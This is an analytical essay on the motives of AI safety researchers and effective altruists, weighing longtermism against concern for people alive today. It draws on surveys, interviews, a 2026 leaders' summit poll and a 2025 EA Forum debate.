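Longtermism led many of Zabel's colleagues to AI, and the simplest explanation is that it leads others there too. But that can't explain why AI's ratings rose between 2022 and 2024, when belief in longtermism fell slightly.

In 2020, 68.5% of EA Survey respondents agreed with an explicit statement of longtermism and 17.7% disagreed. That statement was apparently different from the long-term-future item, which Rethink Priorities introduced only in 2022, and it may have been easier to accept. The difference between 68.5% and 46% could therefore be due to wording, or it could be a real fall in belief. Neither possibility fits the idea that growing belief in longtermism made AI more popular after 2020.

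Concern about AI risk could also lead people to longtermism. In the discussion of Sanjay's question, the forum user Ardenlk argued that believing in a high risk from AI is a reason to accept longtermism. On this argument, longtermism is plausible only if people can predictably affect the far future, and preventing extinction may be the most reliable way to do so. The risk of extinction may be easier to reduce if most of it comes from one source in the near future than if it is made up of many small risks spread over centuries. Ardenlk called this last step "questionable but far from crazy".

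If Ardenlk's account is right, belief in longtermism should have grown as EAs became more worried about AI. It didn't grow between 2022 and 2024, although the FTX scandal and the spread of reasons to worry about AI for the sake of people alive today may have counteracted this effect.

A third possibility is that EAs learn both ideas from the same people. In 2019 Rethink Charity found that members of LessWrong, a forum where people discussed AI risk long before it was a popular subject, had about 2.5 times other respondents' odds of giving AI top priority. They were also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future in the forced choice, and people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to do so. These comparisons adjust for differences such as gender and politics, but people who already worried about AI may have been more likely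 to join LessWrong or seek coaching.

A shared influence could produce the whole correlation only if it correlated at about 0.68 with both belief and the difference score (0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.46). In 2019, group memberships and personal characteristics together explained at most about 15% of the variation in cause preferences. If they explained as much of the variation in longtermist belief, they could produce a correlation of no more than 0.15, about a third of the observed correlation. Membership is a crude measure of what people pick up from friends and reading, so the community's influence could be larger.

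People might also have a trait that leads them to both views. OllieBase, another commenter, suggested a willingness to take abstract arguments seriously. Max H suggested skill at reasoning. If both questions have correct answers, people who are good at getting one right should get the other right more often too, though people who reason badly in the same way would also agree with one another. The finding about low-probability interventions fits OllieBase's suggestion well, since AI safety and longtermism both involve acting on arguments with little direct evidence.

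Another such trait could be a general concern about the future. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) ran eight studies with 6,866 participants from outside the EA movement, asking how much they cared about generations living at various times up to 10,000 years from now. About 20% expressed strong concern that did not decline for more distant generations. Those people were also more concerned about their own future and about how others would remember them. If EAs are similar, those who care most about the far future may also worry most about dying in an AI catastrophe. Longtermism would then correlate with AI ratings even if that fear were the only reason they rated AI highly.

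Finally, the EA Survey may miss many people who fear AI but reject longtermism. Someone who wants to keep their family alive can work at an AI safety organisation without joining a movement devoted to doing the most good. A longtermist with the same fear has more reason to join. If the survey does miss them, longtermists make up a smaller share of the people who worry about AI than it suggests.

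## What reasons do AI safety researchers and other AI experts give?

The evidence on AI safety workers' motives is mostly indirect. We know of no survey that asks them directly why they do the work, though funders and training programmes may hold such answers in unpublished application forms. Researchers have asked safety workers about their personalities, their estimates of the risk, their views on research and who influenced them. Only one study collected AI experts' reasons, and those were for signing an open letter. Most of the interviewees did not work on AI safety.

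### A test of patience

In early 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers alongside its survey of EAs. It recruited almost all of them by posting on LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and about twenty other organisations, and 18% led or helped to lead one. Roughly 60% had been in the field for less than two years. AE Studio donated $40 per eligible response, for a total of $3,720, which implies 93 eligible responses. About a quarter of the sample may therefore not have met its criteria, but stricter exclusions did not change the main results.

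Respondents described their background, completed standard personality scales and rated statements about alignment. Most did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, and most did not expect AGI within five years. Over 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. None of the statements in the published results is about future generations or why respondents chose their work.

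More than 70% of respondents had extremely low discount rates, which Berg and colleagues thought made sense for "rationalist longtermist thinkers". This is weak evidence of longtermism because the survey used the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, in which people choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. In the standard version, the longest wait is about six months. The answers are used to estimate a discount rate, k, such that a person values a sum A received after D days at A ÷ (1 + kD). For someone with a k of 0.0002, $100 in six months is worth about $96.50 today. If the formula held over a thousand years, which nobody has tested, $100 received after that time would be worth about $1.35 today.

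More importantly, the money goes to the respondent, so the choice may reflect patience or a need for cash rather than concern for people in the distant future. The result shows that many alignment researchers are willing to wait for money, which is weak evidence about their moral views.

The personality scales don't distinguish between the two motives either. Alignment researchers scored high on compassion, which covers empathy, fairness and care for the vulnerable, and AE Studio found that EAs outside technical alignment scored even higher. People with either motive could get a high score. Alignment researchers were also more neurotic than the general population, and Berg and colleagues suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion might help explain their interest in AI safety. This fits the Microsoft organiser's suspicion that most people who worry about the end of the world are afraid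 for themselves and those they love. But the EAs were also more neurotic than the general population, so neuroticism doesn't explain why some people chose to work on AI rather than malaria.

AE Studio came closest to asking about motives, with an optional question about what the typical alignment researcher is like. According to a language model's summary of the answers, respondents credited their colleagues with "pragmatic altruism" and a mixture of ambition and intrinsic motivation, as well as intelligence and mathematical ability. These are guesses about other people, and the same respondents were sometimes wrong about their colleagues. For example, they mistakenly thought most of the field expected AGI within five years.

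Recruiting through LessWrong probably also produced a sample with a larger share of longtermists than there is among safety workers overall. In the 2019 EA Survey, LessWrong members were more likely than other respondents to put the long-term future first. An engineer who moved into safety from another team at an AI company and never reads LessWrong had little chance of seeing the survey.

### Asking about the value of the future

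In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) replied.

Bensinger asked people for the chance that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% (mean about 30%) for humanity doing too little technical safety research, and 30% (mean about 40%) for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

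Both questions are about risk and already assume a long-term view, because respondents have to compare the whole future with the best future humanity could have had. If an AI system killed a billion people in 2035 but humanity then recovered and flourished for a million years, this would hardly count as a loss in that comparison. A future in which AI gave everyone alive today a long and comfortable life would count fully as a loss if humanity never achieved more than a small part of its potential.

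Some respondents noticed the ambiguity in the wording. One, who answered 20% to both questions, wrote that they could describe either the destruction of the world or a great future that might have been far better. This respondent chose a figure between the two readings and would have given a lower one for destruction alone. Another answered 50% to the second question, partly because of futures in which AI moulds human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them.

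Readers of the results argued about how much of the future has to be lost for something to count as an existential catastrophe. Bensinger thought that losing one galaxy would not qualify but that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies would. Others wanted to reserve the term for losing most of the future's value. People who have this argument are used to thinking about the very long term. Still, a researcher who only wanted to keep their children alive could have learned the vocabulary at work and answered both questions.

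Estimates also varied by employer, averaging 80% on the second question among the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI and about 28% among those who named another employer. Someone who puts the risk at 80% hardly needs to appeal to future generations to justify the work, unless they think nothing can be done about the risk.

Another survey, from August 2020, is more useful here because its organisers asked 75 people working on AI safety and governance for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI both at any time and within 50 years. The mean estimates were 23% at any time and 12% within 50 years, and the medians were 10% and 5%. On average, respondents placed about half of the risk more than 50 years away, when many of the people alive in 2020 will have died.

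The nearer half of the risk would still have been enough to justify the work for the sake of people alive today. If a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk, as the earlier calculations assumed, a 5% chance of extinction within 50 years implies a cost of about $250 per present life saved. Some of that 5% may not be extinction, because the organisers' definition of existential catastrophe included futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently short of its potential. Yet even if only a tenth of it were extinction, the cost would be $2,500, about half the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. So a typical respondent in 2020 could have defended their job without longtermism, but nobody asked whether they thought of it that way.

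After two conversations with people who might find high probabilities off-putting, one participant in the discussion of Bensinger's results noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low estimates of how soon advanced AI would arrive. If researchers can unintentionally adjust a number to suit their listeners, they can presumably do the same with their reasons, though it isn't clear how common this is. Public estimates of the risk were mostly lower than those in Bensinger's survey, which is consistent with people adapting to their audience. But the averages in three other surveys were also lower, and respondents to those surveys had less reason to be careful.

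### Senior figures on their colleagues' motives

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, which research would help most, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. He did not ask why they worked in the field. He chose people partly for their seniority and range of opinions, and everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available.

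Most of the interviewees understood "existential catastrophe" in Toby Ord's sense, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But the disasters they described would harm different people. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running the economy and leaving humans in a kind of wildlife preserve about the size of Australia. The people there might live quite well, and much of the loss would be the future that humanity no longer controlled. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy trust in banks and courts, and that the economy would collapse. Someone could want to prevent that purely for the sake of the people who would live through it. Nora Belrose gave an AI takeover about a 1% chance. She was more worried about extreme inequality that could become permanent, which she gave about a 5% chance.

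Some answers to McLean's question about mistakes included opinions about motives. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told him that "longtermism was developed basically so that AI safety could be the most important cause" for EAs who reason as utilitarians. If she is right, the concern about AI came first and longtermism was developed to justify it. Zabel had described many of her colleagues as starting with longtermism and coming to AI through it.

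The dates partly support Elmore's claim. People were working on AI safety well before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017. But Parfit published his comparison of the two wars in 1984, when hardly anyone worried about AI, so the moral argument can't have been invented for this purpose. More plausibly, some people who already feared AI found the existing argument useful and helped to spread it. McLean reported the claim as Elmore's opinion and did not test it.

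Elmore also suspected that technical researchers convince themselves that the best way to save the world is to do the work they already find fun. Nanda had written, more mildly, that intellectual satisfaction helped keep him going. Four interviewees thought that many people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that people often defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring". People who defer without realizing it might sincerely give reasons for their work that they have never examined.

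Richard Ngo argued that motives are hard to infer from behaviour. AI safety groups raise money, seek influence in companies and governments, and prefer to hire people who share their concerns. People who wanted power for its own sake would do much the same, so an outside observer finds it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations". It is similarly hard to tell a longtermist from a frightened parent by their behaviour, since both may apply for the same job and do it in the same way.

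Two interviewees complained that AI safety people had been too quick to dismiss worries about racism, sexism and the concentration of power, on the grounds that extinction was "infinitely more important". Some people probably held this attitude for longtermist reasons, but it doesn't require any view about future generations, because the deaths of 8 billion people would by themselves outweigh most other harms.

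### How people came to the work

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey is the closest to a study of motives among people in the field. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the funder surveyed people who were mostly doing longtermist work or interested in it. Rose and Zabel invited 242 people by email, paid each respondent $200 and received 217 replies, a response rate of about 90%. Respondents probably spent around three hours on the questions.

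The basic question was "What was important in your journey towards longtermist priority work?", so respondents described their influences. On one measure, they gave about 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to conversations with particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to meetup groups and discussion platforms. The most influential writers were Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about both the danger of AI and the size of the future, so readers could have taken either reason from them. Singer is best known for arguing that we should help people in extreme poverty and stop mistreating animals. Respondents who credited him may have started from a duty to help others and only later decided that AI was where they could help most.

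Other answers also suggest that some respondents wanted to do good before they cared about any particular cause. Open Philanthropy asked respondents at what age it would have been best to hear about EA and related ideas, and the average answer was 16. Some who wished they had heard even earlier said that as children they were already very interested in ethics and in thinking carefully about how to help others.

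The word "longtermist" in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* is weak evidence of respondents' own reasons. Rose defined "longtermist priority work" as whatever Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff considered a high priority, which in practice meant mostly AI risk, biosecurity and building the EA community. A researcher who worked on AI safety only to protect people alive today would have qualified. Rose also sorted miscellaneous jobs into longtermist and non-longtermist ones based on Rose's own assessment of the motivation for the work.

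A substantial fraction of respondents had not decided between several kinds of longtermist work. This is some evidence of a general altruistic motive, because someone interested only in machine learning would not hesitate between working on AI and on pandemics. That motive could be longtermism, but it could also be a wish to save as many living people as possible from a catastrophe. The funder's advisers had also recommended people whose careers they thought especially valuable, and the final sample left out most people who had considered this work and decided against it. The sample therefore represents the people a longtermist funder most wanted to support in 2020, and many people have since entered AI safety by other routes.

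Training programmes have surveyed people at an earlier stage. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* uses data from AI Safety Support, which helps people enter the field, and from the AGI Safety Fundamentals course to find out what stops people from becoming AI safety researchers. The findings could help programmes recruit, but they don't explain why other people persevered.

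### Why people signed the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then asked some of the first signatories, "What made you decide to sign the open letter?"

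For *Why They're Worried*, a university course paper, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The contributors included computer scientists, a psychiatry professor, a philosopher and company executives, and few worked on AI safety.

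Almost none of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec studied had signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause. They mostly wanted to attract the attention of the public and regulators, or to give companies an excuse to slow down. One contributor thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about".

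A few shared the letter's focus on existential risk. James Koppel, who trained software engineers, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. His argument doesn't depend on future generations, since a 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

Most of the others were worried about harm that had begun or seemed close. Several feared that AI would spread convincing falsehoods widely, manipulate voters or destroy trust in the news. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Many worried about a few companies gaining more power than governments, and some about chatbots that people grow attached to, better scams, AI in war, and the treatment of low-paid workers who label data. All of these are reasons for slowing down AI that concern the present generation, but only a few relate to extinction.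 Struckman and Kupiec generally reported how common each worry was in words such as "several" and "many", so the worries can't be ranked precisely.

The letter also asked whether machines should spread propaganda and automate away all jobs, and people who cared about those questions could sign it in good faith. This makes the gap between the letter and its signatories smaller than it first appears. Even so, the letter's most alarming passages did not reflect the motives of most signatories in this sample. Their public statement was more dramatic than their private motives because they supported a text that someone else had written. This is the reverse of the accusation that longtermists hide their philosophy behind talk of present dangers.

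### What worries AI researchers in general?

The largest of these studies is also the least relevant to AI safety workers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had recently written papers on AI, inviting 99,516 of them in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted these answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories.

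| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

The 3.4% is a slightly narrow measure of concern about dangerous AI, since people who fear losing control of AI systems may be in other categories. Adding alignment and control, disempowerment, "advanced AI" and unspecified fears about safety still gives at most 12%, and some answers in those categories concern ordinary failures.

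Someone can take extinction seriously and still name something else as their greatest worry. When AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed about 2,700 machine-learning researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A person could give that answer and still worry more about misinformation, which they see every day. O'Donovan and colleagues criticized the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they could predict the future. But their own question allowed only one answer, so it can't show how worried people were about everything else.

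O'Donovan and colleagues classified answers by the kind of harm, so we can't tell from their results how many people were thinking about the far future. They present the 3.4% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks", but this conflates existential risks with long-term ones. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone in 2032 is worried about an existential risk in the short term.

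AI safety workers were probably almost absent from O'Donovan and colleagues' sample. Struckman and Kupiec cite an early 2023 estimate that only 80 to 120 people worldwide worked full-time on alignment. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people from a pool of about 165,000 authors, and 4,260 responded. If all 120 alignment workers were in that pool and responded at the average rate, about three would be among the respondents. If there were ten times as many workers, about 31 would be. Since 126 respondents named existential risk, most of them must have had other jobs.

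People who choose to work on AI safety also differ from other AI researchers in exactly the beliefs that such surveys measure. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. He asked them to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and reported the averages separately for three groups:

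| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were between "strongly disagree" and "disagree" on the first statement, that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the other two groups leaned towards agreement. Over all respondents, 43% agreed, but safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, so this figure mostly reflects the views of other respondents. Every group agreed on average that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

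The safety researchers' averages are unreliable. All of them are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example), which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

Field asked about beliefs and familiarity with technical terms, not motives, but 42% of respondents overall agreed with the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. A strong longtermist would be unlikely to accept distance alone as a reason not to worry, so most of those who agreed probably either give the far future little weight or think that work done now can't help. The safety researchers' disagreement is harder to interpret, because they may care more about distant generations or simply expect AGI sooner. They were more inclined than academics to think that existing methods could produce AGI (3.57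 vs. 2.40).

Many AI researchers may not have considered the far future at all. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed researchers who had published at two of the main machine-learning conferences. Most had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead, and most had not heard of AI alignment.

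## What do people choose when the far future and the present call for different work?

Few surveys ask AI safety workers for their reasons, but the projects people favour can also reveal their motives. These choices are more informative when helping people alive now requires different work from helping people who might live later. Wanting to prevent an AI catastrophe in the next ten years reveals little, because success would protect both groups.

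Suppose that half the members of a group are longtermists and the other half care only about the present generation. If 90% of the longtermists and 80% of the others want more AI safety research, learning that someone wants it raises the chance that they are a longtermist from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of the longtermists and 15% of the others support some other project, learning that someone supports it raises the chance to 80%.

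Such a project would have to do little for people alive today and a great deal for later generations. Suppose, for example, that $1 billion would build a disaster shelter where 10,000 people could survive a catastrophe that killed everyone else, and that the chance of such a catastrophe is 1%. In expectation, the shelter would save 100 people alive today at $10 million each, which is 2,000 times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. But if the survivors went on to have 10¹⁴ descendants, Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate, the shelter would cost a tenth of a cent per future life. An EA who wants to fund the shelter and doesn't expect a place in it is almost certainly thinking of the far future.

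### What leaders wanted more of in 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the Summit on Existential Security for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people due to attend, and later published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and the chance of AGI by 2033 at 50%. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. If a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk, as in the earlier calculations, and the whole 25% were extinction within the lifetimes of people alive today, AI safety work would cost $50 per present life saved. Even the lowest estimate anyone gave, 5%, was as high as the 2020 survey's median for the following 50 years, which was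 already enough to make the work better value than malaria nets. On the same assumptions, every respondent could justify working on AI without longtermism, so their jobs are weak evidence of whether they are longtermists.

The organisers also asked whether, on the current margin, the community working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various areas. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

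| Area | Average answer | What success would do for people alive today | What it would do for the far future |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 | Spare them from living under it | A great deal, if the regime would have lasted |
| Better futures | +0.51 | Usually little | A great deal, if the effects last |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 | Possibly save their lives | A great deal |

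"Better futures" work tries to improve the future on the assumption that humanity, or some successor, survives. MacAskill gave two examples in a written debate a year earlier, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). One was making sure that resources outside the solar system are put to their best use. The other was trying to make a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future even if it kills us all. The second example can't help people alive today, because it assumes the AI has killed them.

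MacAskill argued that the public has a strong latent desire to prevent extinction and hardly any to do this kind of work. Using an official US value of about $10 million per life, he calculated that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. Christopher Clay doubted that the official figure matches what the public wants, because far more money goes into saving a life in air transport than in disease prevention. Whatever the exact sum, people want to stay alive, and few want distant galaxies to be used well. MacAskill added that the best future might even require sacrifices from people alive today.

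Of the three areas, better futures therefore depends most on caring about the far future, and its positive score is the survey's best evidence of longtermist motives. If all 59 people rated it, the average of +0.51 means their answers added up to about 30 points. Each person could add at most two points, so at least 15 people, a quarter of the sample, wanted more of this work. If most of them answered "more" rather than "much more", the number of people was closer to 30. Some may have had nearer goals in mind, though, since better government in the 2030s would also improve the future.

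In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or a small group uses AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This was by far the most popular area, with 43 of the 59 wanting more resources for it. Their support is weaker evidence of longtermism, because a lasting dictatorship would also harm people alive now. Someone who counts only the present generation, and who thinks life under a world dictatorship would be half as good, should regard the dictatorship as about half as bad as everyone dying. But they would not care whether it ended a year after that generation died or lasted a million years.

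One respondent prioritized this threat partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand, a reason that has little to do with either motive.

Respondents also commented on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally. One wanted more work on it because the subject is so confused, and another regarded it as part of better futures. People can support this work for reasons that aren't longtermist. The EA Survey's statement about digital minds concerns most of the value in the future, but someone who thinks AI systems may suffer in 2030 can want to help them without having any view about the far future.

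### Why leaders leaned against work on misaligned AI

The slightly negative score for misaligned AI takeover is surprising in a group so worried about AI, but it depends on a few answers. The average of −0.14 comes from 59 answers that sum to −8, so it would have been zero if eight people had chosen the midpoint instead of "less".

A question about whether an area should get more or less money measures how neglected respondents think it is, as well as how important. Someone who thinks that 60% of the money should go to preventing misaligned AI takeover, and believes that it now gets 70%, should answer "less" even though they consider it the most important area. One respondent said that every area deserved much more support and that their answers reflected which were most neglected. Another wanted less spending on preventing AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely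 to deal with it.

Respondents may also have understood the question in different ways. One commenter on the results pointed out that someone who imagined a fixed budget had to ask for less in at least one area to ask for more in another, while someone who imagined a growing budget could ask for more in every area.

The lean against spending more on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more. A simple explanation is that people who expect AGI in 2029 see less time to make it safe. They also tended to give slightly higher estimates of the risk. A motive to protect the present generation would also be strongest for people who expect dangerous AI soon, but the expected dates, which ranged from 2027 to 2045, were too close together for this to explain the difference. Less than 1% of the world's population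 dies each year, so expecting AGI ten years later removes only about 8% of the people alive today from the calculation.

In comments on the risk question, one respondent would not count a future as human disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another would make an exception for a future in which humanity deliberately handed power to a successor species that shared many of its values. A third thought that permanent disempowerment might well happen but needn't make the future bad. These three people seem to care about which values guide the future at least as much as about who survives. That is a longtermist view, and a parent afraid for their children would be unlikely to think this way. However, they are only three of 59 respondents, and the organisers chose which comments to publish.

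### Who was invited

The critic who raised the problem of fixed and growing budgets had a more basic objection, that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then presented their poll answers as the views of AI safety's leaders. Several widely read memos had promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover, which then came top in the poll. The critic guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

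One of the organisers accepted that the guests leaned towards certain views but thought the memos mattered less. The organisers recommended some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, which heavily favoured memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its owners. Many people probably filled in the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser didn't have complete data on this. Disagreements over how to allocate resources were part of the reason for the survey.

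Another commenter named five other schools of thought, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented.

How the organisers invited people may help to explain this. For the first summit, according to CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, a committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, and about 25 other people recommended less well-known contacts. About 160 people were due to attend. CEA said it wanted a useful mixture of people and was not trying to gather those doing the most valuable work. If CEA used similar methods in 2026, people with friends in EA were more likely to be invited than equally senior people without them, and were probably also more likely to be longtermists.

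The objection casts the most doubt on the score for AI-enabled takeover, since the memos could have raised that score directly. It casts less doubt on the inference from better futures. Reading a memo the week before might persuade someone that this work is neglected, but hardly anyone would want more of it without already caring about what happens after their death. Because of the selection, we can't estimate how many leaders in the whole field share that concern.

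### The Existential Choices Debate Week

In March 2025 the EA Forum held a debate that seemed to set the two motives against each other more directly. Users voted on whether extra effort should go to "reducing the chance of our extinction" rather than to "increasing the value of futures where we survive". They voted by placing their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree".

Toby Tremlett, who organised the week, wrote in *Announcing* (2025) that he now saw the longtermism label far less often on the Forum. He thought the reasons Scott Alexander had given in 2022 partly explained this. But he worried that if EAs didn't discuss longtermism, they would overlook projects "not captured by common sense morality or extinction reduction".

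Both options in the statement concern the long-term future of intelligent life, so an EA who would rather pay for malaria nets had no way to say so. The word "our" referred to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including digital minds, so it would not count as extinction if AI systems killed every human and then led good lives of their own. MacAskill pointed out during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* that most AI safety work therefore belonged under increasing the value of the future. He expected few people who understood the statement to agree with it.

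The definition led people with similar worries to vote on opposite sides. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the statement because he thought nearly all the risk from AI concerned the value of futures in which some intelligence survives, even if every human dies. William Kiely thought the definition distorted the words' ordinary meaning, so he ignored it and agreed fairly strongly. The organisers published the final vote only as an image, in *Best of*, but even with an exact count it would be hard to infer what voters were worried about.

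The reasons people gave, collected in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), are easier to use. Many concerned what extra work could achieve. A voter called Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Tremlett himself preferred to prevent extinction, partly because most moral theories recommend it, whereas visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably seem bad today. Derek Shiller leaned the other way, because everybody has a reason to worry about extinction and few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. All of them took the long term seriously, so people who voted differently may still share a motive.

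Other voters doubted that the future would be good. Charlie Harrison feared that people might treat digital minds the way they now treat livestock. John Salter expected the far future to be bad on average, in which case preventing extinction only allows more of it to happen. Asked why he didn't try to cause extinction, he replied that it would be hard without breaking good rules against lying and killing. Salter's concern for the far future is a reason not to prevent extinction, which conflicts with concern for people alive today.

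Someone with a person-affecting view can still prioritize the far future. Michael St Jules, who holds such a view, thinks preventing extinction mainly helps the billions of people who would otherwise die. But if humanity survives, an astronomical number of beings may exist anyway, and their lives could go well or badly. He would give them priority because there are so many. He rejects the usual longtermist reason for preventing extinction, but a survey that treated person-affecting views as the opposite of longtermism would misclassify him.

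Another voter, Tax Geek, selfishly didn't want humanity to go extinct soon, but thought that from an impartial view it made no real difference whether extinction came in 500 years or in 600.

The clearest sign of a far-future motive came from a commenter on *Announcing* who ranked a takeover by misaligned AI as worse than the destruction of all life on Earth. The commenter reasoned that if life on Earth ended, aliens might settle the same region of space, and their values might be closer to ours than the AI's would be. The commenter applied this ranking even to a takeover in which the AI keeps most humans alive, which nobody who cared only about people alive today could do.

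### Longtermists who would still choose to prevent extinction

Support for better-futures work is decent evidence that someone is a longtermist, but opposition to it is weak evidence that they aren't, because there are also longtermist reasons to focus on preventing extinction.

The effects of an action may fade over time. In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried about this more for improvements in society's values or institutions than for preventing extinction. Work on better futures might then depend on lock-in, an event in the near future that fixes those values for good. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, partly because AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. Two people who care equally about the far future could therefore fund different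 work because they disagree about how likely lock-in and extinction are this century.

Longtermists can also disagree about how good the best future would be. MacAskill described a future in which a large, happy population lives in peace in the solar system for five billion years. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars, so if value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, this future achieves only a very small fraction of what is possible. On that view, a tiny chance of filling all those stars, with near-term extinction otherwise, could be better than a guarantee of the peaceful solar system. MacAskill found this conclusion "wild". But if the peaceful solar system is close to the best we could hope for, survival may secure most of the possible value, and a longtermist has less reason to fund work on better futures.

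Several people rejected the idea that one must choose between the two goals. Peter Wildeford noted that much policy work on catastrophes deals with many threats at once, most of which would not cause extinction. A commenter on *Announcing* compared an AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because it could make your life much worse if you survived. If the best projects serve both goals, people will seldom face a choice that reveals their motives, and those who do may be choosing between projects that are not the best for either goal.

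The forum user jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, thought EAs shouldn't hold this debate in public. Jackva argued that settling the question would change little, because few projects fall clearly on one side. Weighing extinction against other losses also made EAs look out of touch, in jackva's view, and risked repeating the "communicative mistakes of 2022". Tremlett replied that he had meant the week for people within EA, not as outreach. If others shared jackva's worry, some people with strong views about the far future may have stayed out of a public vote because of how it would look.

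### From leaders to ordinary staff

The 2026 survey suggests that a substantial minority of leaders, and perhaps half, care enough about the far future that it affects which work they want to fund. This is consistent with the 2024 survey of EA leaders, who would have given 45% of the money to longtermist causes. These leaders' estimates of the risk would justify the work even if they stopped believing in longtermism, so the 2026 survey does not suggest that they would then leave the field. Their concern for the far future probably affects how they divide resources within the field, for example between stopping a takeover and planning for what comes after, more than whether they stay in it.

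The same may not be true of ordinary staff. The summit's guests were there because they help set the field's strategy, and people who spend years thinking about strategy have probably encountered longtermist arguments and formed a view on them. A security engineer at an AI company can do excellent work without ever encountering them. The surveys of rank-and-file researchers didn't include questions about these trade-offs, so the two groups can't be compared directly.

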